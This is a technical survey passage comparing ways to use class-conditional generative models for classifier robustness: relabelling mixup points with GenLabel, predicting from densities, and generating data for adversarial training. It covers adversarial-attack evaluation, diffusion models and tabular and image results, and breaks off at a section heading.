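# Generative models for classifier robustness: relabelling and generating training data compared with predicting from the density

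## Class-conditional densities and the ways they can make a classifier robust

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They do well on inputs that resemble those examples but are less dependable on others. An attacker can change the answer by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Fog or a new camera also lowers accuracy, and a network trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten classes even to a picture of something else. A classifier is robust to the extent that it stays accurate, or declines to answer, under such conditions.

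Generative models offer one way to make classifiers more robust. A generative model learns what the inputs of each class look like, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only to tell the classes apart. An engineer can use a generative model to produce or label training data for an ordinary classifier, to make the predictions itself, or to filter or clean a classifier's inputs. The choice between using it for training data and using it for prediction matters most, because it determines whether the generative model is still running when someone attacks the system.

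### From densities to class probabilities

Write x for the input and y for its class. A discriminative classifier outputs p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, and contains no model of the inputs themselves. A generative classifier starts from the class-conditional density p(x|y), which measures how probable the input x is among inputs of class y. It also needs the prior p(y), the share of all inputs that belong to class y. The joint probability of an input and a class factors in two ways,

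p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y) = p(y|x) p(x),

and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

In Bayes' rule, p(x) is the sum of p(x|c) p(c) over all classes c, and p(y|x) is called the posterior. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, point out that the rule has the same form as a softmax, the last layer of an ordinary neural classifier. A softmax exponentiates each class's score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. In a generative classifier, each score is log p(x, y), so it has a definite meaning.

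Suppose a sensor returns one number, which follows a Gaussian with mean 0 for class A and mean 3 for class B, both with standard deviation 1. At a reading of x = 1, the density is 0.242 under A and 0.054 under B. If the classes are equally common, the priors cancel and the posterior probability of A is 0.242 / (0.242 + 0.054) = 0.82. If B is nine times as common as A, the posterior drops to (0.1 × 0.242) / (0.1 × 0.242 + 0.9 × 0.054) = 0.33, so the prediction changes from A to B even though the densities are the same.

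At x = 10, again with equal priors, the density of B is about 10¹¹ times that of A, so the posterior of B is 1 to ten decimal places. But the density of B is itself below 10⁻¹¹, so practically no reading from either class falls there. Dividing by p(x) removes the information that the input is unusual. With a generative classifier we can still inspect p(x), which a discriminative classifier doesn't model.

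### Fewer examples, higher final error

In the sensor example, the log of the ratio between the two posteriors is 4.5 − 3x, a straight line. Logistic regression, the simplest discriminative classifier, fits such a line directly, without modelling the densities. The same family of decision rules can therefore be fitted in two ways, and Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, asked which is better. Their generative classifier was naive Bayes, which treats the features of an input as independent within each class. The prevailing view, which they trace to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, was that one should solve the classification problem directly rather than solve the harder problem of modelling p(x|y) first.

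The received view holds with unlimited data, because logistic regression converges to the best linear classifier and naive Bayes, which also learns a linear rule, can at most equal it. But with n features, logistic regression needs on the order of n examples to get near its final error, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n. Each naive Bayes parameter is a frequency or an average, and the chance that any one of them is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so keeping them all accurate takes little extra data. The logarithmic rate also requires that few inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Ng and Jordan tested 15 small public datasets, and on most of them naive Bayes did better with few examples and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the data grew. A few datasets did not show this pattern, probably because they were too small.

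It is less clear how far this carries over to modern networks. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers from scratch on nine text datasets and found that the pattern depends on model size. One-layer generative models had no advantage on small samples. At six layers, a text diffusion model did best with little data and the discriminative encoder did best with plenty, as the old theory predicts. At twelve layers, generative models still did best on small samples, but a masked language model, which only approximates a joint density, did best with plenty of data.

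They also deleted random words from the inputs. The twelve-layer diffusion model lost a tenth of its score when 54% of the words were deleted, compared with 51% for the discriminative encoder and only 38% for a generative model that reads text left to right. In this test, one generative classifier was slightly more robust than the discriminative one and the other was less robust, which suggests that being generative is not enough to make a classifier robust.

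### Attacks and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The threat model defines which changes are allowed. The usual threat model for images, ℓ∞, lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, commonly 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 threat model instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

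Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing this exactly is intractable in general. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This is an upper bound, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. Certified robustness instead relies on a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size alters the prediction. This gives a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

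The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It nudges the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, pulls the result back inside the threat model, and repeats. Adversarial training builds the attack into learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

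where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, S for the set of allowed changes δ, and E for the average over labelled data. The inner maximisation finds the worst allowed change to each training input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to do well on those worst cases. Their network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

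Later papers reported much higher figures, many of them wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one that uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, nearly all scored below their published robust accuracy, 13 of them by more than ten points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

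In one of their examples, a defended CIFAR-10 network produced scores so large that its posterior rounded to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounded to 0, so PGD had no gradient to follow. This is called gradient masking, where an attack fails because it lacks a useful gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change any predictions, but this alone gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness. A generative classifier's scores are log densities, which add up over thousands of pixels in an image, so saturation like that at x = 10 in the sensor example is likely and worth checking for.

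RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, is the usual benchmark for robustness. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 entry at a perturbation limit of 8/255 is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under attack. Robustness lowers accuracy on clean images, where the 98 models in that track average 87.5% and the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5%.

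The leaderboard excludes classifiers with zero gradients, randomness in the prediction, or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because standard attacks tend to fail on them whether or not they are robust. Generative defences often have one of these properties, so researchers test them with other protocols, such as a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over repeated random draws. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) averages over 20 draws. Croce and colleagues warn that such averaging may not be enough, so a score obtained this way should not be compared with a leaderboard score without further argument.

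### Shifted inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Without an attacker, a classifier can still fail in two ways, which call for opposite responses. The first is distribution shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs change, as when a road-sign classifier trained in summer is shown signs covered in snow. Each sign still has a correct label, which the classifier should predict. RobustBench measures one form of shift by averaging accuracy over many kinds and strengths of image corruption, so its score reflects typical rather than worst-case performance.

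An out-of-distribution input belongs to none of the training classes or comes from a different source, like a chest X-ray given to the road-sign classifier. No label is correct for it, so the system should decline to answer. Snow on a sign may lower p(x|y) for every class without causing an error, as long as the correct class still ranks first. Rejecting the X-ray, however, depends on the absolute level of p(x), and a filter that rejects every input with low p(x) may well discard snowy signs too, including those the classifier would have read correctly.

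### What each family of density model can compute

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes two abilities that a generative model may have: drawing new samples and evaluating the density at a given point. Generating training data requires only samples, but labelling an existing point or predicting with Bayes' rule requires p(x|y) at that point, or at least the ratios between classes. Evaluating a density is difficult because it must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, and for images nobody can compute that integral for an arbitrary network. Each family of generative models handles this problem differently.

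| Family | Density at a given input | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Exact | One mean and one covariance matrix per class |
| Kernel density estimate | Exact | A small Gaussian on every training point of the class, averaged |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Exact | Several Gaussians, each varying mainly along a few directions |
| Normalising flow | Exact | An invertible network that maps inputs to simple noise |
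| Autoregressive model | Exact | A product of predictions, each pixel or word given the earlier ones |
| Variational autoencoder | Lower bound | A network that decodes hidden variables into inputs |
| Diffusion model | Lower bound | A network that removes noise step by step |
| Energy-based model | Up to an unknown constant | A network that scores inputs |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | None | A network that turns noise into samples |

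"Exact" means that the density can be calculated without approximation. A single Gaussian fitted to photographs has an exact density but still describes them poorly. Simple models are more useful on data with few features, for which *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) uses Gaussians and kernel estimates. Factor analysers make Gaussians practical for data with more features by reducing the number of parameters. For a 784-pixel image, a full covariance matrix has 307,720 free entries, while a factor analyser with ten directions of variation plus separate noise for each pixel has 8,624 parameters.

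Flows and autoregressive models are deep networks that compute exact densities, but *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows* (2023) describes a drawback of each. A flow must be invertible, so its hidden representation needs as many dimensions as the input. An autoregressive model generates one element at a time, which makes it very slow to sample from.

A classifier that compares lower bounds on log density can choose the wrong class if the bounds are looser for some classes than for others. Suppose the true class leads by 3 units of log density, but its bound is 5 units too low and the rival's is only 1 unit too low. The rival's bound is then higher by 1. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the bounds are similarly loose across classes. Energy-based models have a comparable problem if each class has its own model, because each model then has its own unknown constant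 and the comparison fails. A single network that scores all pairs of input and class has only one constant, which cancels in Bayes' rule. A GAN provides no density to use in Bayes' rule.

### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

Diffusion models now produce state-of-the-art images, audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), and most recent work on generative robustness uses them. Such a model has a fixed process that destroys an input and a learned process that restores it. The destruction takes T small steps. Step t shrinks the current input slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₜ:

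xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · (fresh noise).

Nobody has to run the steps one by one. Since Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is again Gaussian, a single formula jumps from the clean input x₀ to any level:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At ᾱₜ = 0.25, for instance, the noisy input is half the original plus 0.87 times the noise.

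Going backwards is hard because, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the true reverse step depends on the entire data distribution. A neural network approximates it. Training picks a clean input, a random level t and a random ε, forms xₜ, and asks the network for a guess ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖². To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and repeats

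xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ · ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z,

where z is a small dose of fresh noise, scaled by σₜ and left out at the last step.

A noise predictor is also a denoiser, because solving the jump formula for x₀ turns the noise guess ε̂ into a guess of the clean input, (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ. Dividing −ε̂ by √(1 − ᾱₜ) gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which the log density of noisy inputs rises fastest. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) treats denoising and score estimation as two descriptions of the same information.

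*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) describes the theoretical objective as a lower bound on the log-likelihood, log p(x), and the loss used in practice as a simplification of it. The bound is a weighted sum of the network's squared errors over all noise levels. The simplified loss weights every level equally, so computing the bound from a trained model requires restoring the weights. Feeding the label y to the network along with xₜ and t makes the model class-conditional, and the errors then approximate log p(x|y) for that class. A diffusion classifier picks the class with the smallest error.

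### Where the density enters

A class-conditional density can be used only to prepare the training data. The engineer draws labelled samples from it or uses its posterior to relabel existing points, as GenLabel does for averaged pairs of inputs. The experiments in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) add up to 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10. The deployed classifier is an ordinary network, so it runs as fast as any other and can be tested with the standard AutoAttack. Errors in the density affect it only through the training set, where correctly labelled real examples can outweigh them.

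When a classifier predicts from the density, errors in the density estimate directly affect its predictions. Each prediction requires p(x|y) for every class, which a diffusion model estimates from many noisy copies of the input. An attacker can also target the density estimate itself. However, the system keeps p(x), which it can use to detect unlikely inputs such as x = 10.

Screening uses only p(x). Li and colleagues reject an input when its −log p(x) exceeds the training average by a chosen number of standard deviations. Cleaning, or purification, passes the input through a generative model to remove the attacker's change before an ordinary classifier labels it. Earlier defences did this with GANs, autoregressive models and autoencoders. However, a generative model trained separately from the classifier may rely on quite different features, and Li and colleagues argue that it can then miss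 attacks aimed at the classifier.

Using a density to classify, screen or clean inputs relies on the conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the regions where real data of the predicted class occur. If so, a good density estimate can reveal them. Justin Gilmer and colleagues challenged this conjecture in 2018 with a synthetic task, classifying points on spheres. Where it fails, even a perfect estimate of p(x) cannot detect adversarial examples. Training on generated or relabelled data depends less on the density, because the trained classifier does not use it to evaluate attacked inputs.

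## Relabelling mixed training points with a learned density

One way to use a density on training data alone is to correct the labels of artificial training points. The points in question come from mixup, which draws two labelled inputs at random, averages them with a random weight λ, and averages their labels with the same weight:

x_mix = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂, y_mix = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂.

A label here is a list of class probabilities, so mixing 70% of a cat image with 30% of a dog image gives the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. The mixing weight λ, 0.7 in this example, comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when α = 1. The mixed points fill the gaps between classes, where an ordinary classifier has no data to constrain it. They usually raise accuracy on image benchmarks.

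Mixup can substantially lower accuracy on data with few features. Sohn and colleagues built a problem with two classes, each consisting of two circles, on which ordinary training reached 91.3% accuracy and mixup 57.7%. On one dataset from OpenML, a public repository of mostly tabular data, mixup lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 54.4%. They attribute such losses to two faults in the labels mixup gives to mixed points. Their method, GenLabel, replaces those labels with ones computed from class-conditional densities.

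### Mixed points that land on another class

Mixup averages two training points and their labels regardless of what lies between the points. If a mixed point falls among examples of a class that has no weight in its label, the label conflicts with those of the surrounding examples, a problem called manifold intrusion.

The smallest example has three points on a line, with −1 and +1 in class 1 and 0 in class 2. Mixing the outer points equally gives a point at 0 labelled class 1, in the same place as the class 2 point. To measure the harm this label does, Sohn and colleagues fit a V-shaped classifier that gives class 1 the probability |x|/(2θ) up to |x| = 2θ, and 1 beyond that. Its decision boundaries are at −θ and +θ, so its margin, the distance from a boundary to the nearest training point, is the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, which is at most 1/2.

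With squared error and uniform λ, the two pairs of unlike points add a loss proportional to (2θ − 1)², which is smallest at θ = 1/2. The pair of outer points adds a loss proportional to θ, because a narrower region for class 2 conflicts with the labels of fewer of their mixed points. The published optimum with all three pairs is θ = 7/16, so intrusion reduces the margin from 1/2 to 7/16. However, the derivation omits a factor of 2 from the outer pair's loss but includes it for the other pairs. Restoring the factor moves the optimum to 3/8, so intrusion reduces the margin by 1/8, twice the published reduction.

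To see whether this matters on real data, they took 38 OpenML datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features. They discarded every mixed point whose nearest training example belonged to neither parent's class. Accuracy rose by more than 1% on 24 datasets and stayed within 1% on the other 14. The later conference version has only seven datasets, all with balanced classes. Discarding these points raised accuracy on six, but by more than one point on only two.

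Intrusion also occurs in text. Mixup for text averages embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent sentences, so nobody can read the result. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an adaptor that lets a large language model turn a mixed embedding into a sentence. Many of the sentences did not fit their mixed labels, and some belonged to a class unrelated to either original sentence.

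Discarding the intruding points removes the contradiction but wastes data, because each point could be correctly relabelled as another example of the class it landed on. AdaMixup, an earlier method, learns which mixtures to avoid and takes about three times as much computation as GenLabel.

### Labels that change in a straight line

Mixup's labels can be poor even when no other training point lies between the two being mixed. Sohn and colleagues show this with softmax regression, which computes one linear score per class and applies a softmax. Their training set has one point per class, at (−5, 5), (5, 5) and (−5, −5). Along the line from the third point to the second, mixup's label for class 2 rises linearly from 0 to 1.

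A softmax model fits such a line badly. The ratio between two of its class probabilities changes exponentially along any straight path, so the probabilities tend to follow an S-shaped logistic curve. Approximating a straight line over the 14 units between the two points requires almost equal weights for the two classes, about (−0.9, 1.1) and (−1.1, 0.9). The classifier with the largest margin has weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Mixup gives a much smaller margin than training without augmentation.

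They then replaced λ in the label with the logistic curve

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−40 (λ − 1/2))),

and the model reached the largest possible margin. For a 60:40 mixture the straight line gives 0.6 and the curve gives 0.98.

A second example tracks the direction of a two-class logistic regression's weight vector. The maximum-margin direction is 45°. At a weight length of 25, ordinary training gives a direction of about 40°, mixup 54° and mixup with GenLabel 45°. As the weights grow, ordinary training slowly approaches 45° but mixup does not.

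On real data the advantage is smaller. After removing intruding points, Sohn and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on 160 OpenML datasets. Logistic labels raised accuracy on 87, made no difference on 23 and lowered it on 50. For the conference version they removed 27 datasets that were redundant versions of others, and its percentages correspond to 63 gains, 22 ties and 48 losses. If the results on the remaining datasets did not change, 24 of the 27 redundant datasets had counted as gains. The corrected results modestly favour logistic labels and suggest that one fixed curve does not suit every dataset. The right steepness depends on how far each class spreads, which a density model estimates.

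### The GenLabel procedure

GenLabel has five steps:

1. Fit a density p(x|c) to the training inputs of each class c. The preprint uses a single Gaussian or a kernel density estimate. The conference version adds a nearest-neighbour estimate, which depends on the distance from x to the closest example of the class.
2. Draw two training points and a weight λ, and mix them as in ordinary mixup.
3. Evaluate every class's density at the mixed point and divide by the total, which gives class c the share p(x_mix|c) / Σ p(x_mix|c′).
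4. Blend the result with mixup's own label: γ · y_gen + (1 − γ) · y_mix. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 0 is plain mixup. In the tabular experiments, cross-validation selects γ.
5. Train an ordinary discriminative classifier on the mixed point and the blended label, using cross-entropy loss.

In a one-dimensional example, three equally common classes have Gaussian densities with means −2, 0 and 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Mixing the points −2 and 2 equally gives 0, which mixup labels half left class and half right class. But 0 is four standard deviations from both outer means, so each outer class's density there is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, times the middle class's. GenLabel relabels the point using these densities and gives the middle class a weight of 0.999.

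Mixing −2 from the left class with 2 from the right class, at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, gives the point −0.8. Mixup labels it 0.7 left and 0.3 right. The densities give about 0.17 to the left class, 0.83 to the middle class and less than one in a million to the right. Blending the two labels at γ = 0.5 gives 0.43, 0.42 and 0.15. The left class still has the largest share, so a cautious choice of γ only partly corrects the label when a mixed point falls in another class's region.

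The logistic curve follows from the same formula. For two Gaussian classes with means one unit apart and standard deviation σ, a point a fraction λ of the way from the first mean to the second has the label

1 / (1 + exp(−(λ − 1/2) / σ²))

for the second class. At λ = 0.6 this is 0.99995 when σ = 0.1, but 0.60 when σ = 0.5. Mixup's straight line is therefore about right for classes that overlap heavily and much too soft for classes that are well separated.

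For inputs that a simple density describes badly, Sohn and colleagues fit the densities to a network's features (the activations just before its last layer). In the preprint, they train one network in the ordinary way and fit a density per class to its features. They then train a second network from scratch on mixed inputs, using the first network's features to determine the labels. The conference version uses a single network, freezes its feature extractor and retrains only the last layer. This takes less computation, but the relabelled points can no longer change the features, so any exploitable weakness in the features remains.

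### GenLabel as distillation

If the classes are equally common, the priors in Bayes' rule cancel, which leaves

p(c|x) = p(x|c) / Σ p(x|c′),

the label from step 3. GenLabel thus asks a generative classifier for its posterior at each mixed point and trains a discriminative classifier to reproduce it. When the classes are unbalanced, the published formula omits the priors and differs from the posterior. In the sensor example of the previous section, where class B was nine times as common as A, GenLabel would label the reading x = 1 as 0.82 A, although the true posterior is 0.33. Multiplying each density by its class's share of the data fixes this.

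Knowledge distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's predicted probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives the standard loss as a combination of two terms, one for the observed label and one that pulls the student towards the teacher's softened prediction. GenLabel's loss has the same form, with mixup's label in place of the observed one and a generative classifier as the teacher. Pseudo-labelling generated images is also distillation, but with a discriminative teacher.

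With γ = 1, a sufficiently flexible student trained on unlimited mixed points would match the generative classifier wherever mixup places points. Elsewhere the density does not constrain the student. A less flexible student may be unable to match its teacher even at the mixed points. Logistic regression can match two Gaussians with the same covariance, whose log odds are linear in x, but it can only approximate the curved boundary between Gaussians with different covariances. Richardson and Weiss tested the separate question of whether the student inherits its teacher's robustness, using data with known densities.

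### Accuracy on tabular data

The main experiment compares GenLabel with several alternatives, all using logistic regression except the generative classifier. Sohn and colleagues chose the type of density by cross-validation and kept only datasets on which a Gaussian or kernel density classified more than 95% of the training points correctly. That left 109 of 160 datasets in the preprint and 82 of 133 in the conference version, so both sets of results cover only datasets where the densities at least separate the classes. The table gives the percentage of datasets on which GenLabel did better, about the same, or worse.

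| GenLabel compared with | Preprint, 109 datasets (ties within 0.5%) | Conference, 82 datasets (exact ties only) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 37.6 / 31.2 / 31.2 | 47.6 / 7.3 / 45.1 |
| Mixup | 59.6 / 17.4 / 23.0 | 54.9 / 7.3 / 35.4 |
| Mixup without intruding points | 56.9 / 16.5 / 26.6 | 53.7 / 6.1 / 39.0 |
| AdaMixup | 46.8 / 25.7 / 27.5 | 45.1 / 9.8 / 45.1 |
| Gaussian generative classifier | 44.0 / 23.9 / 32.1 | 52.4 / 3.7 / 41.5 |

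Some of the conference rows add up to slightly less than 100, as published. GenLabel clearly improves on mixup, but the comparison with ordinary training in the first row matters more to someone who isn't already committed to mixup. In the conference version, GenLabel beat ordinary training on 39 datasets and lost on 37, a nearly even split. Since γ = 0 is plain mixup, a perfect choice of γ would never do worse than mixup. GenLabel lost to mixup on about a third of the datasets, which suggests that cross-validation often could not identify the best γ on such small datasets.

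The last row compares training on the density's labels with predicting from the density. When both methods used Gaussians, Sohn and colleagues found that training did better on 62.4% of the 109 datasets and worse on 33.9%. The trained classifier can outperform the density because it also learns from mixup's labels, and because a linear classifier smooths over some of the density's errors. On OpenML dataset 830, the Gaussian classifier reached 78.7%, mixup 76.3% and the combination 86.1%.

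With two-hidden-layer networks, the gap between the network's accuracy and the density's is wider when the density is poor. On dataset 1055, a Gaussian classifier was only 40.8% accurate, yet the network trained with Gaussian labels reached 79.8%, compared with 78.8% for mixup. Dataset 1014 is similar, with the density at 48.4% and the trained network at 80.8%. Both are favourable cases, since they are among the 16 datasets where GenLabel did best, but they illustrate how a blended label can limit the harm from a density too inaccurate to use as a classifier.

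### Robustness in theory and under attack

Sohn and colleagues also prove a theorem about robustness. For any classifier that labels all the training points correctly, and under the assumptions below,

mixup loss > GenLabel loss ≥ adversarial loss,

where the adversarial loss is the average loss after the worst allowed change to each training point. They conclude that GenLabel makes mixup more robust, because its loss is a tighter upper bound on the adversarial loss.

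The theorem has narrow assumptions. All three quantities are second-order Taylor approximations of the actual losses. The data come from two Gaussian classes, centred at −1 and +1 along one axis, with the same correlations and spreads that differ by a factor of less than 3.7. The result holds in the limit where both classes shrink to points. It covers logistic regression and fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero.

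The attack is also limited to an ℓ2 radius proportional to the smallest absolute cosine between any training input and the model's gradient at that input. If even one training input is at right angles to its gradient, the radius is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing about perturbed inputs.

Even where all this holds, minimising a tighter bound need not produce a more robust classifier. Subtracting a constant from a loose bound makes it tighter without changing which classifier minimises it. In the paper's illustration, with 20 points per class in two dimensions, GenLabel's loss is lower than mixup's at every angle of the weight vector, but the same angle minimises both losses and the adversarial loss.

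The preprint tests robustness with the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack that takes a single gradient step. For logistic regression, GenLabel raised mixup's robust accuracy by 5 to 15 points on 16 datasets. For two-layer networks, it raised it by 10 to 30 points on another selection of datasets. On dataset 312, a network's robust accuracy rose from 66.2% to 82.1%. But the authors selected these datasets because GenLabel did best on them, so the results don't show how often such gains occur.

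The conference version replaces this test with a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, so gradient masking cannot weaken it. Sohn and colleagues report that, on 13 balanced datasets with fewer than 500 examples each, GenLabel had higher robust accuracy than mixup on nine and lower on four. Compared with ordinary training, its robust accuracy was higher on seven, equal on three and lower on three. For each dataset they counted the better of two density models, which favours GenLabel. On dataset 468, GenLabel beat mixup's robust accuracy of 37.3% with Gaussian labels (42.7%) but not with nearest-neighbour labels (32.7%).

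The preprint's abstract claims improvements in both accuracy and adversarial robustness, while the conference abstract claims only improved accuracy. The conference version keeps the theorem and the robustness experiments, but warns that mixup methods produce less robust models than adversarial training and should not be the only defence. The measurements support the conference version's narrower claim.

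### Small gains on images

For images, Sohn and colleagues fit the densities while the network trains. They model each class as a Gaussian in the network's feature space, with the same variance in all directions, and update the Gaussians with each batch using a running average. The label contains only the two most likely classes. On the CIFAR datasets and TinyImageNet, the weight γ was between 0.05 and 0.15, so at least 85% of the label came from mixup.

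GenLabel's gains over mixup were small. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 95.7% to 96.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.7% to 14.3%. An undefended network scored 16.9% under the same attack, so relabelling recovered about half of the accuracy mixup had lost. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 18.4% to 19.6%, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 55.4% to 56.5%.

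The attacks were also weak by current standards. The CIFAR-10 attacker could change each pixel by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, and the CIFAR-100 attacker by at most 1/255. Even so, GenLabel's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was far below that of the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, so it cannot replace adversarial training on images.

### Errors in the density between classes

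Mixup places many of its points in the gaps between classes, where there are few real examples to constrain the density. Small errors in the fit can therefore cause large errors in the labels. If we remove the middle class from the earlier example, the remaining two classes have means at −2 and 2 and a true standard deviation of 0.5, so the point 0 should be labelled half and half. But if the fit puts the right class's standard deviation at 0.4, the left class gets 0.986 of the label. Both densities are tiny at that point, but the label is calculated by dividing each density by their sum, so even a tiny absolute difference can produce a confident label.

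In this example, γ = 0.1 limits the damage by reducing the left class's share to 0.55. More features make the problem worse. If the features are independent within each class, their log densities add, so consistent errors accumulate and push the labels towards 0 or 1.

Sohn and colleagues measured the effect of a bad fit on four small datasets. On Iris and Wine, where the Gaussian classifier labelled at least 98% of the training data correctly, GenLabel improved on mixup by 8.4 and 1.9 points. On Glass, where the classifier labelled 64% correctly, GenLabel scored 4.6 points below mixup. On Abalone, where it labelled 62% correctly, GenLabel and mixup scored almost the same.

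It is worth testing the density as a classifier before using its labels, but accuracy on the training set is a weak test. A kernel estimate with narrow kernels puts a spike on every training point, so it can classify the training set almost perfectly even if its values between the points are meaningless. Held-out accuracy is more informative, but it is still a poor guide to regions that contain no real data. One safeguard is to compare the labels from two different density models and lower γ where they disagree.

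### Soft labels from newer generative models

A stronger density model might give better labels between classes. Sohn and colleagues suggest flows and diffusion models for datasets that Gaussians and kernels fit badly, but leave this to future work. One obstacle is the amount of computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes that it grows in proportion to the number of classes. Relabelling one mixed point for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 500,000 density evaluations, one per class for each point, and mixup draws new points in every pass through the data.

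Another option is to choose the label first and then find an input that fits it. GenMix, by Sohn and colleagues, searches for points where two class densities have a chosen ratio and discards any point where a third class is more likely than either. GANs don't provide a density, so the method uses e⁻ᵈ instead, where d is the distance from the input to the nearest output the generator can produce for that class. On the digits 7 and 9, with 500 training images each, GenMix had an error of 2.13%, compared with 2.32% for mixup and 2.72% for ordinary training.

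Conditional image generators make the search unnecessary, since an engineer can request a mixture of classes directly. *GeMix* (2025) does this for medical images with a conditional GAN. It draws random class proportions that favour one class and uses them as the label. But an image generated from a 60:40 request may not have a posterior of 60:40.

Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, found that it often doesn't. They used a diffusion model to generate series of images that change gradually from one class to another, starting each series from the same noise. The visible content did not change in step with the requested proportions, which they attribute partly to the model's training on images with a single class each. They therefore relabel the images using CLIP, a network trained on images together with their captions. For each image they compute λ_E, its position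 on the line between the two classes' average CLIP features, and set the label to

1 / (1 + exp(−s (λ_E − 1/2))).

GenLabel would give the same formula if the two classes were Gaussian in CLIP's feature space, centred on those averages, with the same variance v in every direction. The steepness s would then be the squared distance between the averages, divided by v. Luo and colleagues use one value of s for every pair of classes, which in GenLabel's terms treats all pairs as equally well separated. Their aim is calibration, which is a different property from robustness to attack. A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and they report better calibration than earlier methods.

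For text, Kong and colleagues use a language model instead of a density to relabel mixed sentences. The same model reconstructs each sentence and assigns its new label, which reduced manifold intrusion in their experiments. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) avoids an external labeller by mixing the predictive distributions for the two inputs rather than their labels. In a small classification example, this gave more reasonable decision boundaries than ordinary mixup, but manifold intrusion returned when the mixing took place in an embedding.

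*Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (Heinonen, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) uses only the noising process of diffusion models and fits no density. The method adds noise or blur to training images and moves each label towards equal probabilities as the image degrades. At the default setting, an image with equal amounts of signal and noise keeps half of its original label. The method spreads the lost probability evenly over all classes, whereas a posterior computed from a density would shift it towards the classes that look most similar under noise.

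The method still works well against image corruption. Combined with the strongest standard augmentation that Heinonen and colleagues tested, it reduced the error on corrupted images from 12.1% to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.9% to 28.5% on CIFAR-100. The error on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 3.4% to 4.0%. Mixup alone left the corrupted CIFAR-10 error unchanged at 21.9%, although the researchers say they struggled to get good results from it. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average corrupted error fell from 58.2% to 54.8%. Most of that gain came from noise and defocus blur, which resemble the training degradations. On the other eleven types of corruption, the error fell by at most about two points. The researchers did not test the method against adversarial attacks.

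## Generating labelled data for adversarial training

GenLabel's training points are mixtures of existing ones, and on images they added little robustness. A generative model can also supply new images for adversarial training. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues noted that mixup and similar augmentations had failed to improve adversarially trained models. They suggest that augmented images are too similar to the originals to help much. Generated images raised their models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points, and the top ten entries on RobustBench now all use such images.

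### Why robustness takes more data

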